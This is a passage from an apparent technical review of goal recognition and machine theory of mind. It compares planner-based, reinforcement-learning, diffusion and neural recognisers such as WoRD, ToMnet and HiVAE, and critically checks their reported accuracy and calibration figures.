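| Blocks | 0.80 / 0.39 | 1.00 / 0.64 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 0.40 / 0.71 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 0.90 / 0.44 | 0.90 / 0.59 | 1.00 / 0.65 | 0.80 / 0.56 |
| Grid | 0.80 / 0.59 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.78 | 0.50 / 0.75 |

The planner-based method seldom missed the true goal. With 10 percent of the steps visible, it ranked the true goal first in at least 90 percent of problems, but other goals often tied for first, which lowered its precision. Wrong actions hurt the second measure most. Adding up the values was more robust in Blocks and Hanoi, where it scored 0.90 and 0.95 in the last column, but it also scored only 0.50 on the grid.

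Amado and colleagues replaced the planner with learning, but they still needed an expert to describe what each action does, because their software built simulators automatically from planning descriptions. The learned values describe an agent that tries to reach its goal quickly, which is also the assumption behind inverse planning. None of the values in the tables come from observing the agents whose goals the system has to recognise.

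Nageris and colleagues replaced the tables with neural networks, which can take images or the joint positions of a robot arm as input. One of their measures is the number of standard deviations between each observed action and the average action under a goal's policy. They average these distances along the trace, apply softmax to the negative averages, and use the results as likelihoods in Bayes' rule. These numbers rank the goals, but they aren't the probabilities of the observations, so the posterior may not be calibrated.

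Nageris and colleagues treat high confidence as a strength. They measure it as the difference in probability between the two most probable goals, divided by the probability of the most probable one. On grid problems it averaged 71 percent for their networks, 9 percent for the Q-learning recogniser and 13 percent for Ramírez and Geffner's method. But they deliberately chose ambiguous problems. In the version with two goals, an efficient agent can take six of its nine steps before an observer can tell which goal it is pursuing.

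With 10 percent of the steps visible in that version, Ramírez and Geffner's method gave both goals the same probability in all ten tests. The networks identified the correct goal every time, with an average confidence of 77 percent. If the visible steps suited both goals equally well, the networks must have used something other than efficiency. The observed agents came from a related learning algorithm in the same environment, so they may have had the same arbitrary preferences among equally short paths.

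Elhadad and colleagues' park test gives some support to this explanation. Their counts of visited squares suggest that the Q-learning program had learned to prefer starting east for both goals, although a route starting north was just as short for one of them. The program then did no better than chance at inferring the goals of agents that started north. Confidence based on such shared habits would not carry over to agents with different habits.

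### Inferring teams as well as goals

When several agents act at once, the observer may also need to work out who is cooperating with whom. Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition*, studied four agents stacking blocks in two teams of two. There are six ways to assign the agents to the teams, and each team has 1,092 possible goals, so there are 6 × 1,092 × 1,092 = 7,154,784 combinations of teams and goals.

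A single network replaces the separate policies. It takes the state of the blocks, the identity of the acting agent, a possible team and a possible goal, and outputs a probability for each action. To test a combination of team and goal, the recogniser changes only those two inputs and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the observed actions. This sum is a proper log-likelihood, except that each probability has a lower limit of 10^−10 so that one unexpected action cannot rule out a combination completely.

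A team's score depends only on its own members and goal, so the total for a combination is the sum of the two teams' scores. For any division into teams, the best combination is therefore each team's best goal, which the recogniser can find without building all 1,192,464 pairs. It can also skip a division whose best possible total is too low for the top ten. At the last step it built 10 complete combinations instead of 7.15 million. Over whole trajectories the search ran 2.4 to 2.9 times as fast as an exhaustive one and produced the same top-ranked answer at every step.

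By the end of every test, the recogniser had identified the correct teams and goals, even when a fifth of the steps were randomly disturbed. This is less impressive than it sounds, because by then it had received the whole trajectory, including the finished stacks, and it subtracted points for goals the agents had not achieved. Thomas and colleagues found that it identified the teams after 1.6 steps on average. Without disturbances, it needed 6.4 of the 7 steps to identify the goals as well.

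Each noise level had only five trajectories. They seem to come from the same policy that the recogniser used for scoring, which would make its model of the agents unusually accurate. The two teams also worked in separate areas with their own blocks. If they had competed for blocks, one team's best action could have depended on the other's goal, and adding up separate scores might no longer have worked.

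### Generating paths with a diffusion model

The policies above predict one action at a time. Anschel and Keren's system, WoRD, models whole paths instead, using a diffusion model trained on recorded or simulated movement. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by practising on examples to which the designer has added noise. Here each example is a path of 100 positions, and noise enters in 100 small steps. After step i, the noisy path is

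√a(i) × original path + √(1 − a(i)) × random noise,

where a(i) falls as i increases. The network receives the noisy path, the step number and the coordinates of the goal, and learns to estimate the noise. Repeatedly removing part of the estimated noise then produces a path to that goal.

Training has two stages. The network first learns to generate paths from the goal's coordinates alone. It then learns to use partial observations, which are noisy measurements of the first 30 to 90 percent of each path. Anschel and Keren separate the stages because a network trained on goals and observations together can learn to copy the observed positions without learning how agents move.

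To recognise a goal, WoRD generates 50 paths for each candidate and guides them towards the observations. After each denoising step, it shifts a path in the direction that makes the observations more probable, so positions far from the corresponding observation move the most. Accuracy depends heavily on the strength of this guidance. In a test world with two goals, WoRD identified the correct goal 93 percent of the time at the normal setting, 49 percent with no guidance, and 59 percent with guidance five times as strong.

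WoRD then weights each goal by how well its paths fit the observations. A path's likelihood is proportional to exp(−D/2), where D is the total squared distance between the path and the measurements, in units of the measurement noise. If goals A and B have equal priors, and D is 2 for a path to A and 6 for a path to B, the probability of A is 0.88. The pseudocode in Anschel and Keren's appendix omits the division by two, which would raise the probability to 0.98.

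In theory, averaging over guided paths can also distort the probabilities of the goals. In the earlier road example, half of an accurate model's paths to A and 80 percent of its paths to B would follow the observed road. Averaging the fit over these unguided paths would preserve that ratio and give A its correct probability of 0.38. Guidance pulls nearly all the paths for both goals onto the observed road, so they fit about equally well and the probability of A moves towards 0.5. An exact calculation would correct for how much the guidance changed each path. WoRD doesn't make this correction, so only tests can show whether its probabilities are accurate.

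To save time, WoRD updates its previous path for each goal after every observation by adding noise up to step 20 and then removing the noise. This requires a fifth of the work of generating the paths from pure noise. An update takes 7 to 12 milliseconds for two to four goals, compared with under 3 milliseconds for a direct classifier and under 2 for hand-specified filters.

This warm start was also more accurate in the two-goal world, at 93.1 percent against 89.4 percent for starting from noise each time. The noise schedule may partly explain this. With Anschel and Keren's settings, a training path at step 100 still retains about 60 percent of its original values, so the network never trains on the pure noise it is given when it starts from noise.

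### Results in simulations and real traffic

Anschel and Keren tested WoRD in three simulated worlds and on two sets of real recordings from Germany: vehicles at three roundabouts and pedestrians at four intersections. They compared it with five other recognisers:

- a simple rule based on distance and heading
- a hand-specified Kalman filter, which keeps a single bell-shaped estimate of the agent's state for each goal
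- a particle filter, which also relies on hand-written dynamics but represents its beliefs with many weighted samples
- a recurrent network used as a direct classifier and trained with cross-entropy
- the Reverse Diffuser, which uses WoRD's own network but starts from noise at every update and weights the paths without guiding them first

The table shows how often each method gave the true goal the highest probability, as a percentage of all time steps.

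| Method | Simulation, 3 goals | Simulation, 4 goals and long shared paths | Roundabouts | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and heading | 64.2 | 38.4 | 32.8 | 27.4 |
| Kalman filter | 81.4 | 58.7 | 53.1 | 31.4 |
| Particle filter | 74.8 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 54.2 |
| Direct classifier | 88.4 | 67.8 | 63.4 | 57.1 |
| Reverse Diffuser | 84.3 | 70.4 | 64.9 | 58.6 |
| WoRD | 84.6 | 78.2 | 71.3 | 65.7 |

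The direct classifier was most accurate in the simplest simulation, where paths to different goals separate early, and WoRD was most accurate in the other three settings. WoRD's lead over the classifier is clear in the harder simulation, but the margins of error overlap in the real recordings. The Brier scores, where lower is better, are stronger evidence for WoRD in those recordings. It scored 0.22 to the classifier's 0.32 at the roundabouts and 0.25 to 0.39 on pedestrians, and these differences are larger than the margins of error.

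The Kalman filter's accuracy fell by 50 points between the simplest simulation and the real pedestrians. Anschel and Keren attribute this drop to the hand-written model of motion. But the particle filter also has hand-written dynamics, and its accuracy fell by only 21 points, compared with 19 for WoRD and 31 for the classifier. Much of the Kalman filter's drop must therefore come from something else, such as its use of a single bell-shaped estimate for each goal.

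### Confident mistakes at roundabouts

Anschel and Keren's most striking result is the rate of confident mistakes, which are time steps when a method gives a wrong goal a probability of at least 0.92. At the roundabouts, they report a rate of 14.1 percent for WoRD and 48.4 percent for the direct classifier. But the classifier's rate is inconsistent with its top-ranked goal being wrong only 36.6 percent of the time, because a method cannot be confidently wrong more often than it is wrong.

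The Brier scores also put an upper limit on how often each method makes confident mistakes. In a confident mistake, the method gives the wrong goal a probability of at least 0.92 and the true goal at most 0.08, so the prediction's Brier score is at least 0.92² + 0.92² = 1.69. Dividing the method's average Brier score by 1.69 gives this limit.

| Method, at roundabouts | Top-ranked goal wrong | Reported confident mistakes | Brier score | Most confident mistakes possible |
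|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 46.9% | 29.8% | 0.42 | 25% |
| Particle filter | 37.3% | 24.7% | 0.31 | 18% |
| Direct classifier | 36.6% | 48.4% | 0.32 | 19% |
| Reverse Diffuser | 35.1% | 22.4% | 0.27 | 16% |
| WoRD | 28.7% | 14.1% | 0.22 | 13% |

Every reported rate is above its limit, though WoRD's is above by only a small amount, which rounding and sampling error could explain. WoRD's 14.1 percent also conflicts with another of its results. WoRD reportedly gave the true goal an average probability of 0.34 in the worst tenth of all time steps, but that average could not exceed 0.08 if more than a tenth of the steps were confident mistakes.

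Anschel and Keren must have calculated at least one of these measures differently from how they define it. WoRD may well make fewer confident mistakes than the classifier, since its Brier score is better, but the reported gap between 14 and 48 percent is unreliable.

### Whether cross-entropy is to blame

Anschel and Keren attribute the classifier's overconfidence at roundabouts to its cross-entropy loss, but committing to a goal too early lowers that loss only if the network can memorise its training traces.

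The simplest simulation also counts against their explanation. The classifier used the same cross-entropy loss there, yet its Brier score was 0.12, about the same as WoRD's 0.13. It still produced good probabilities with that loss when the test cases resembled the training data.

Another difference may matter more: for the real recordings, Anschel and Keren tested each method on a location left out of its training data. They state that the classifier's outputs are fixed to the goals it was trained on, but they don't explain how those outputs correspond to the exits of a new roundabout. If an output that stood for a northern exit in training stands for a western one in the test, the classifier can assign high probability to the wrong exit, whatever its loss function. Testing it on new traces from roundabouts in its training data would help to separate this problem from overfitting.

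Leaving the test location out of training also conflicts with one of WoRD's stated assumptions, that the system trains in the same environment where people will use it. WoRD receives no map, so at a new intersection it can use only the goals' coordinates and the observed movement. Its results there suggest that the assumption is stricter than necessary for traffic, where roundabouts and intersections are similar. They don't show that WoRD could infer goals in a space with walls that were absent from its training data.

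### Changing the list of goals

WoRD takes a goal's coordinates as input, so Anschel and Keren could change the list of candidate goals without retraining it. In the world with two goals, they added irrelevant destinations away from the agent's usual paths. Adding two lowered WoRD's accuracy from 93 to 82 percent, and adding six lowered it to 75 percent. But WoRD also became less confident, with the average probability of its top-ranked goal falling from 0.91 to 0.60.

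They also removed the true goal from the list, leaving the other goal and two irrelevant destinations. At the end of the path, the Kalman filter gave one of these wrong goals a probability of at least 0.9 in every episode, the particle filter in 38 percent of episodes, and WoRD in 3 percent. But WoRD still gave its top-ranked goal an average probability of 0.80, almost as high as the particle filter's 0.82. As with the hot chocolate in the kitchen example, Bayes' rule can only divide the probability among the listed goals. To notice that the true goal is missing, an observer would also have to check how well the best candidate explains the behaviour before rescaling the probabilities to sum to one.

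## Predicting an unfamiliar agent from a few episodes

A network that predicts what an agent will do does not need a list of candidate goals. The best-known example is ToMnet, which Rabinowitz and colleagues trained on many different agents in small mazes. It is named after theory of mind, the psychological term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others.

ToMnet consists of three networks that are trained together. The character network takes recordings of an agent's past episodes, turns each one into a list of numbers, and adds up the lists to get the agent's character vector. The mental-state network takes the character vector and the current episode so far, and produces a second set of numbers. The prediction network takes the outputs of the other two networks and the current state of the maze. It outputs a probability for each possible next action, the probability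 that the agent will consume each object, and a map of the squares the agent will probably visit, with earlier visits counting for more.

The rest of the recording contains the correct answers for all three outputs, so nobody has to label the agent's goal, although the object the agent consumes is almost a goal label.

### The weights as a prior and the vector as a posterior

For each training example, the program picks an agent, shows ToMnet a few of its past episodes, and has it predict the agent's behaviour in a new maze. The weights are the same for every agent, so they can store only what holds across the population. Information specific to one agent has to come from its past episodes, which ToMnet summarises in a vector. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore compare the weights to a prior and the vector to a posterior.

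ToMnet can be compared to Bayesian inference because it is trained with a cross-entropy loss, which is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are correct. Given a handful of past episodes, the best prediction is an average of the predictions for every agent in the population, weighted by how probable each agent is based on those episodes. Bayes' rule gives the same average, although ToMnet never applies the rule explicitly.

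The first experiment used agents simple enough for an exact answer. Each agent ignored the maze and chose among five actions with fixed probabilities. The researchers drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how evenly an agent spreads its choices. At α = 0.01 nearly every agent repeats a single action, while at α = 3 most agents mix all five. If an agent has taken an action n times in N observations, the Bayes-optimal probability that it will take that action next is

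(n + α) / (N + 5α).

Before any observation, the probability that an agent steps left is 0.2 in both populations. After one step left, the probability that the next step is also left is 0.96 at α = 0.01 and 0.25 at α = 3. After five steps left in a row, these probabilities rise to 0.99 and 0.40.

The researchers trained a separate ToMnet for each value of α, using 1,000 agents and up to ten observed actions per agent. The networks' predictions closely matched the exact Bayesian answer. Each network did worse on agents from a population with a different α, as a Bayesian observer with the wrong prior would. A network trained on two populations, with α = 0.01 and α = 3, learned to infer which one an agent came from. Two different actions in a row are strong evidence for α = 3, because they are about 20 times as probable as at α = 0.01.

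The way a network combines episodes limits what it can learn from them. ToMnet adds up its episode vectors, so five similar observations produce a total about five times as large as one. *ToMCAT* (2025), which reuses the three-part design to model teammates, averages the vectors instead. The average is the same after one step to the left as after five, so a network that receives only the average must make the same prediction in both cases, although the correct probability of another step left is 0.25 after one and 0.40 after five.

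### Agents with a favourite object

In the second experiment, each agent planned the best route through an 11-by-11 maze with four objects, one of which it usually valued far more than the others. ToMnet's predictions improved as it saw more of an agent's past moves. Even with no past moves to go on, it predicted better than chance, because all the agents shared some behaviour. For example, an agent shut in a chamber with one object would take that object to end the episode and avoid further penalties.

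The researchers then gave one agent in five a much larger penalty per step, so these agents usually took the nearest object. If an agent had gone a long way for an orange object, ToMnet predicted it would seek the orange object again from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had taken the shortest path to a green object, ToMnet predicted it would generally take whatever was close. A network that only stored the last object consumed couldn't make this distinction. The evidence comes from example mazes rather than an overall measure of accuracy.

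### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

The agents in the third experiment were neural networks trained to visit a subgoal and then consume their preferred object. Some were blind, some could see a 5-by-5 area but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet learned from 120 agents and then predicted the behaviour of 120 others. The agents were less varied than these numbers suggest, because each set came from only 30 trained networks. The researchers used each network four times, switching the objects' identities to change its preference.

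The table shows the cross-entropy on the new agents, where lower is better.

| Information ToMnet received | Next action | Objects consumed | Squares visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state only | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Current state and current episode | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Current state and past episodes | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| All three | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

A loss of 1.12 means the network gave the agent's actual next action a geometric mean probability of about 0.33, and a loss of 0.73 corresponds to about 0.48. Past episodes accounted for most of the improvement in predicting the consumed objects, which makes sense because each agent's preference never changed.

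The full network's action loss was almost the same on the training agents, at 0.72. When the researchers swapped character vectors between agents, the loss on new agents rose to 1.69, which is worse than the 1.61 of an observer that has no information and gives each of the five actions a probability of 0.2.

### Objects that move unseen

Psychologists use the Sally-Anne test to find out whether children understand false beliefs. Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child then has to say where Sally will look for it.

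Rabinowitz and colleagues built a similar test into their mazes. When an agent reached the subgoal, the four other objects had a one-in-ten chance of swapping places. An agent that saw its preferred object move became much less likely to turn back towards the old location. If the swap happened out of sight, the agent's next move was unaffected. ToMnet's input showed the whole maze, including swaps the agent had not seen, so it had to predict how the agent would act on outdated information.

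When tested on 40 new agents, ToMnet predicted this pattern, though it somewhat overestimated the effect of distant swaps. It also predicted that agents would correct their course later. Its predictions followed much the same pattern when it had been trained on episodes without any swaps, which the researchers found the most surprising result.

That result also has a simpler possible explanation. A network can learn from ordinary episodes that agents don't react to things outside their field of view. This is enough to predict that a distant swap won't change the agent's next move, even if the network doesn't represent where the agent believes the object is.

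The researchers needed labels to train ToMnet to state agents' beliefs explicitly. They trained the agents to report a probability for every possible location of each object, then trained ToMnet to predict these reports from behaviour. People don't provide such reports at every step, and the researchers doubt that the method will scale in its current form. The reports also came from a separate output that didn't influence the agents' actions, so ToMnet could predict a report correctly without identifying what caused the behaviour.

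### Traits that change the prediction network

ToMnet gives the character vector to the prediction network as one more input. *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the vector to generate the weights of two layers in that network, so each agent effectively gets its own predictor.

Suppose one feature measures how close a key is. If a trait enters a single layer as an input, it can only add a fixed amount to the score for "go to the key", however close the key is. If the trait instead sets the feature's weight, closeness can matter a great deal for one agent and not at all for another. ToMnet can also learn such interactions through its non-linear layers, but they are not built into its design.

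The researchers tested both networks on 32 kinds of simulated actor, each of which had to pick up a key and reach a door in its preferred colour. The actors differed in preferred colour, field of view and search strategy. Some wandered at random, while others guessed where an object was and went to check. During training, the actors gave the observer labels showing whether they currently intended to find, go to or pick up something.

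After training on a mixture of all the actors, the trait model identified the intentions of the guess-checking actors 82.1 percent of the time, compared with 75.9 percent for a ToMnet of similar size. They predicted the next action correctly 60.5 and 59.6 percent of the time, respectively, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

Both networks identified intentions much less accurately when they were trained on one type of actor at a time, without returning to earlier types. When training started with random searchers, accuracy on the guess-checking actors fell to 54.6 percent for the trait model and 46.6 percent for ToMnet. Training on many agents therefore works much better when their examples are mixed, but mixing them may be impractical for an observer that meets people one after another.

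### Learning about goals from visual experience

Inverse planning starts from a list of possible goals. Powers and Plaut (2018) point out in *Learning the goal-structure of actions in a connectionist network without inverse planning* that it isn't clear where knowledge of those goals comes from. Their connectionist model, a neural network intended to explain human cognition, has no such list and instead predicts actions from statistical regularities in its past visual experience.

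Powers and Plaut compared the model with the mouse movements of people who were predicting a trajectory. Like the people, the model at first expected efficient motion and then quickly adjusted to the path it observed. Its adjustments were sensitive to continuously varying sub-goals that nobody had given it. A model can therefore also learn from experience the expectation of efficiency that Baker and colleagues wrote into their planning model. As in Baker and colleagues' experiments, however, the comparison measures only how well the model agrees with people.

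### Whether a good predictor represents goals

ToMnet's vectors offer some evidence that it represents goals. When the researchers limited the character vector to two numbers, the vectors of 100 agents formed groups according to their favourite objects, even when the network was trained only to predict the next action. However, most of these agents differed only in what they valued, so there was little else for the vector to encode.

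The agents trained by reinforcement learning varied more, and the researchers could see hardly any structure in the eight-number vectors representing them. After the researchers added a penalty for the amount of information in each vector, two of the numbers came to represent the type of agent, two represented its favourite object, and four went unused. The vectors also split the agents without memory by whether they followed walls on the right or the left, a difference the researchers hadn't known about.

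Structure in a vector shows that information is present, but not that the network's predictions depend on it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) distinguishes probes from interventions on this basis. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a fact, such as the agent's goal, from the network's internal activity. An intervention changes that activity to see whether the output changes as expected.

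A probe may succeed by computing the answer itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. For example, an agent walking straight towards a red square is probably going there, and a classifier could learn this from the agent's positions alone. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore compares its probes with others that receive only the raw observations.

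The strongest evidence that networks represent agents' goals comes from Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained networks on recordings of agents that visited coloured locations in a particular order, either by moving through a grid or by controlling a simulated four-legged robot. The networks learned to predict the next action and observation without any information about the agents' goals. In the grid, a linear probe could read the current subgoal from the network's activity, and the probe's confidence increased as the agent moved.

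The researchers then trained a small controller for each subgoal. Each controller altered the activity in one layer, while the original network's weights stayed fixed. Switching the controllers on in the right order made the network complete longer sequences of subgoals, in orders that it had not been trained on. The researchers trained the controllers with subgoal labels and examples from more skilful agents, so some of the ability may have come from the controllers. Still, such a simple change would be unlikely to produce whole sequences unless the network already represented, in some organised way, how to reach the subgoals.

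*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that networks don't encode goals directly. In its experiment, up to 1,000 small networks were each trained on one of two tasks, and a classifier could not identify a network's task from its weights. This result is compatible with that of Kobayashi and colleagues, who looked for another agent's goal in a network's activity, rather than the network's own goal in its weights.

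A more direct objection is that a network can predict well by tracking something that merely correlates with a goal. Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mind the Gap* that such shortcuts can explain many of deep learning's apparent successes in theory of mind, because the tasks have been too narrow. Calling part of a network "desire" doesn't solve this problem. In *HiVAE*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) name three levels of a network after beliefs, desires and intentions, but acknowledge that nothing ties the levels to actual mental states.

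HiVAE was tested on simulated walks across a campus map with 3,185 points. The table shows Brier scores for HiVAE, ToMnet and a Bayesian model that infers the destination from the current path.

| Share of path visible | Bayesian model | ToMnet | HiVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

ToMnet did better than the Bayesian model early in the walk and much worse near the end, when position alone is a strong clue to the destination. HiVAE scored far better than either, but its scores are suspicious because it did almost equally well with a quarter of the path and with nearly all of it, even though a walker's destination should become clearer along the way. The training and test walks came from the same 100 simulated walkers, who always took the shortest path, so HiVAE may have scored well partly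 by memorising routes.

### Supplying the mental states as labels

Later in 2026, the same group trained a network with labels for mental states. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated walkers with fixed preferences among 24 places and beliefs about which were open. All the places were open, so any belief that one was closed was false. The network estimates a walker's preferences and beliefs from earlier walks. It then predicts the destination using only those estimates and a summary of the current path.

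With half the path visible, the network predicted the destinations of familiar walkers correctly 36.3 percent of the time, and an inverse planner with the right model of movement scored 34.8 percent. On unfamiliar walkers, the planner scored 40.4 percent and the network 36.1 percent. With the whole path visible, the planner scored 93.1 percent on familiar walkers and the network 55.6 percent. The researchers attribute part of the network's lower score on full paths to its averaging over every step, which reduces the weight of the final position.

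Restricting the network to the required estimates didn't make it less accurate than a similar network that had the same labels but predicted destinations from its own summaries of earlier walks. On unfamiliar walkers with new combinations of false beliefs, the restricted network scored 38.0 percent at the halfway point, and the other network scored 28.8 percent.

The researchers then edited the estimates to see how the predictions changed. When they replaced a walker's preferences with an equal preference for all places of another type, such as places to eat, the predicted probability of that type rose by about a third. Marking the walker's destination as closed had much less effect, lowering its probability by only 0.015 for familiar walkers and 0.024 for unfamiliar ones. Removing the belief estimate from the network lowered its accuracy by no more than one percentage point, even though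 beliefs and preferences both produced the behaviour and the full network had labels for both.

The researchers also made the same edits to the simulated walkers themselves and checked where they went. The network's top prediction matched the walker's new destination in 6 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the type of edit and how common false beliefs were. Its top five predictions included the new destination in 33 to 47 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for five random guesses among 24 places.

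Real recordings contain no labels for beliefs or desires. Doering and colleagues argue that without these labels, nobody can distinguish a network that infers mental states from one that has learned something correlated with them. They suggest natural experiments as a partial substitute, such as a transport disruption announced at a known time. Researchers could mark the service as unavailable in the network's estimate of people's beliefs and check whether the routes it predicts change as people's actual routes did after the announcement.

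## Adding planners and pretrained language models

Recorded behaviour lacks labels for mental states, and it also lacks other useful knowledge. A few hundred recorded walks don't include the shortest route between every two places, and a list of kitchen actions doesn't show what a coffee grinder is for. A planner can calculate the routes from a map, and a language model has learned from large amounts of text what people do with grinders. Researchers have added both to goal recognisers and have also tested language models as recognisers on their own.

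### Plan costs as features

Ramírez and Geffner's formula converts plan costs into probabilities in a fixed way, with β as the only number to adjust. Duhamel, Maynard and Kabanza (2020), in *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition*, instead used plan costs as input features for a network, which learned from examples how much they reveal about the goal. A planner calculates the cost c of getting from each observed position s(t) to each candidate goal g. The feature for step t is the amount by which that step reduced the cost:

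c(s(t − 1), g) − c(s(t), g).

It is positive if the step brought the agent closer to the goal and negative if it took the agent further away.

Over a whole trace, these features add up to the cost from the starting point minus the cost from the latest position. This sum is −Δ in the path-cost formula that Maynard and colleagues used for navigation, so a network that weights all steps equally can rank the goals as that formula does. But a network can also learn unequal weights. Suppose a person walks three steps away from a shop and then three steps back. The features are −1, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1, so Δ is 0, just as it would be if the person had stood still. A network can learn to give the recent steps more weight, or to rely less on all the features if the people in its training data often wander.

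The researchers tested this on 489 recorded paths of pedestrians outside a shop, with five destinations, using 391 paths for training and the other 98 for testing. The network with plan costs was more accurate than an LSTM that received only coordinates, although the paper plots the accuracies without listing them. Planning can't explain the whole gain, because a version that used straight-line distances instead of plan costs, and so needed no planner or map, also beat the coordinate network. Part of the benefit probably came from describing each step in relation to the goals, a relationship the coordinate network had to learn from 391 examples.

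Duhamel and colleagues also gave the planner wrong step costs for grid maps, adding up to 10 to some or all of them. The network with plan costs coped better with these errors than the path-cost formula. However, this network also received pictures showing the obstacles and goals, so it had accurate information that the formula lacked.

### Filling the gaps in a trace

A planner can also help a network reconstruct actions that the observer missed. *Robust Neuro-Symbolic Goal and Plan Recognition* (Amado, Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2023) rebuilds the full sequence of states separately for each candidate goal. When no single action leads from one state to the next observed one, an LSTM estimates which facts will be true in the state that comes next. A program uses the domain description to list the states the agent could reach, and drops those that differ too much from the LSTM's estimate. From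 the rest, it picks the state that a fast planning heuristic estimates is closest to both the next observation and the goal.

The program repeats this until it reaches the goal or gives up. It can skip observations it can't fit in, which protects it from errors in the trace. The recogniser chooses the goal whose rebuilt sequence contains the most observations, breaking ties in favour of the shorter sequence.

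The researchers trained on 80 plans in each of four domains and tested on 20 others, with six candidate goals per problem. In the noisy tests, a fifth of the observations were wrong. They removed the network or the heuristic to see what each contributed. The table gives precision in percent, averaged over observability levels from 10 to 100 percent.

| Domain | Network only | Heuristic only | Both | Ramírez and Geffner's earlier method |
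|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 92 | 80 | 95 | 40 |
| Blocksworld, noisy | 84 | 63 | 91 | 7 |
| Logistics | 72 | 84 | 82 | 44 |
| Logistics, noisy | 73 | 82 | 80 | 40 |
| Lights puzzle, from pictures | 86 | 56 | 93 | 20 |
| Lights puzzle, noisy | 86 | 58 | 87 | 20 |
| Sliding tiles, from pictures | 85 | 74 | 97 | 18 |
| Sliding tiles, noisy | 78 | 70 | 94 | 18 |

The combination did best in every domain except Logistics, where the heuristic alone scored two points higher. Amado and colleagues attribute this to the many possible orders of delivery, as Borrajo and colleagues did when their LSTM did poorly in Logistics. The network-only version still used the domain description to list the reachable states, so its scores don't show what a network can do without written knowledge of the domain.

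The last column makes the gains look larger than they are. Ramírez and Geffner's earlier method assumes optimal plans, so a single wrong observation can rule out the true goal. Without noise, their later, probabilistic method scored 73 percent in Blocksworld and 60 percent in Logistics, but the noisy tests did not include it.

### Planners and learned habits in a real kitchen

The agents in those tests followed plans generated by a planner. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues, 2023) instead used recordings of up to 36 people cooking one of five dishes.

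In one example, a person drinks two beers on the sofa and then walks to the toilet. Two planner-based recognisers didn't rank the toilet first until the fifth of the last six steps, when the person was already in the bathroom. Drinking beer isn't part of an efficient plan for any of the remaining goals, so it counted equally against all of them. A recogniser that also used the probability of each fact given each goal ranked the toilet first after one step. The researchers chose those probabilities by hand for this example.

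In the kitchen tests, a program learned the probabilities from recordings. It used naive Bayes, which multiplies the probabilities of all the facts in the current state, just as the tea-and-coffee table multiplies those of the kettle and the mug. The combined recogniser takes a weighted average of the two posteriors:

P(g | O) = (1 − w) × P(g | O, planner) + w × P(g | O, learned).

The weight w falls as observations accumulate, and it falls later if the learned model had more training examples. With five training examples, w is 0.48 at the start, 0.25 after 22 or 23 observations, and less than 0.01 after 60.

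The learned model was more accurate during roughly the first 10 to 20 percent of a recording, and the planner-based method was more accurate after that. The weighted average was at least about as accurate as either. With three to seven training examples, it was clearly more accurate than both at some points between 3 and 30 percent of the recording. The researchers chose the constants in the weighting formula by trying many values, apparently on the same recordings used to test the methods, so the results may somewhat overstate the weighted average's advantage.

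These results support learning from behaviour but not neural networks in particular. An LSTM never exceeded 25 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent for guessing among the five dishes. Ramírez and Geffner's planning method became less accurate after the first fifth of the recording because the planner could no longer find good plans within its 340-second limit. Wilken and colleagues therefore used a variant that plans from the current state and does not have to reproduce the observed actions.

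### A network as a rival to search, or as its guide

*Neural Bayesian goal inference for symbolic planning domains* (Mann, 2021) compared neural networks with sequential inverse plan search, a Bayesian method that models how the agent plans. The search keeps many guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After every action, it extends the plans, gives more weight to guesses that predicted the action, and replaces poor ones. Mann's networks instead predict the goal from a numerical encoding of the observed states.

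When the training problems resembled the test problems, the networks were much faster than the search and about as accurate in the later part of a trace. The search was more accurate early on, and when the training problems were less similar. This is the reverse of the kitchen result, where the learned model did better early. This is probably because people in a kitchen have habits that reveal their goals before plan costs do, whereas behaviour in formal planning problems depends more directly on the goal.

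Mann suggests combining the two methods by letting a network propose guesses for the search to test. The network need not be accurate, because the search can correct for how often the network proposes each goal. Suppose tea and coffee have equal priors, but the network proposes tea three times in four. Each tea guess then starts with a weight of 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67 and each coffee guess with 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. With enough guesses, the posterior is the same as without the network, provided that every possible goal has some chance of being proposed. An accurate network would make the search faster because fewer of its guesses would be wrong.

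### Fine-tuning a language model on game traces

Planners depend on a description of what actions do, which is hard to write for an open-ended game. In *Language Model-Based Player Goal Recognition in Open-World Digital Games*, Kim, Goslen and colleagues (2023) instead tried a pretrained language model, the smallest version of T5. It has 60 million parameters and had been trained on about 700 gigabytes of English text. They trained it further to output players' goals from the game's logs, using data from the 144 Crystal Island players who had stated their goals in the game's planning tool. They entered the logs as text so that the words for places and actions kept the associations T5 had learned.

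They also added evidence against each goal to the input. A program searched the training data for actions that almost never occurred with a given goal at a similar point in time. For example, if people making tea almost never touch the grinder, touching it would be listed as evidence against tea. This is meant to keep the network from ignoring a rare but informative action when most of the trace fits the wrong goal.

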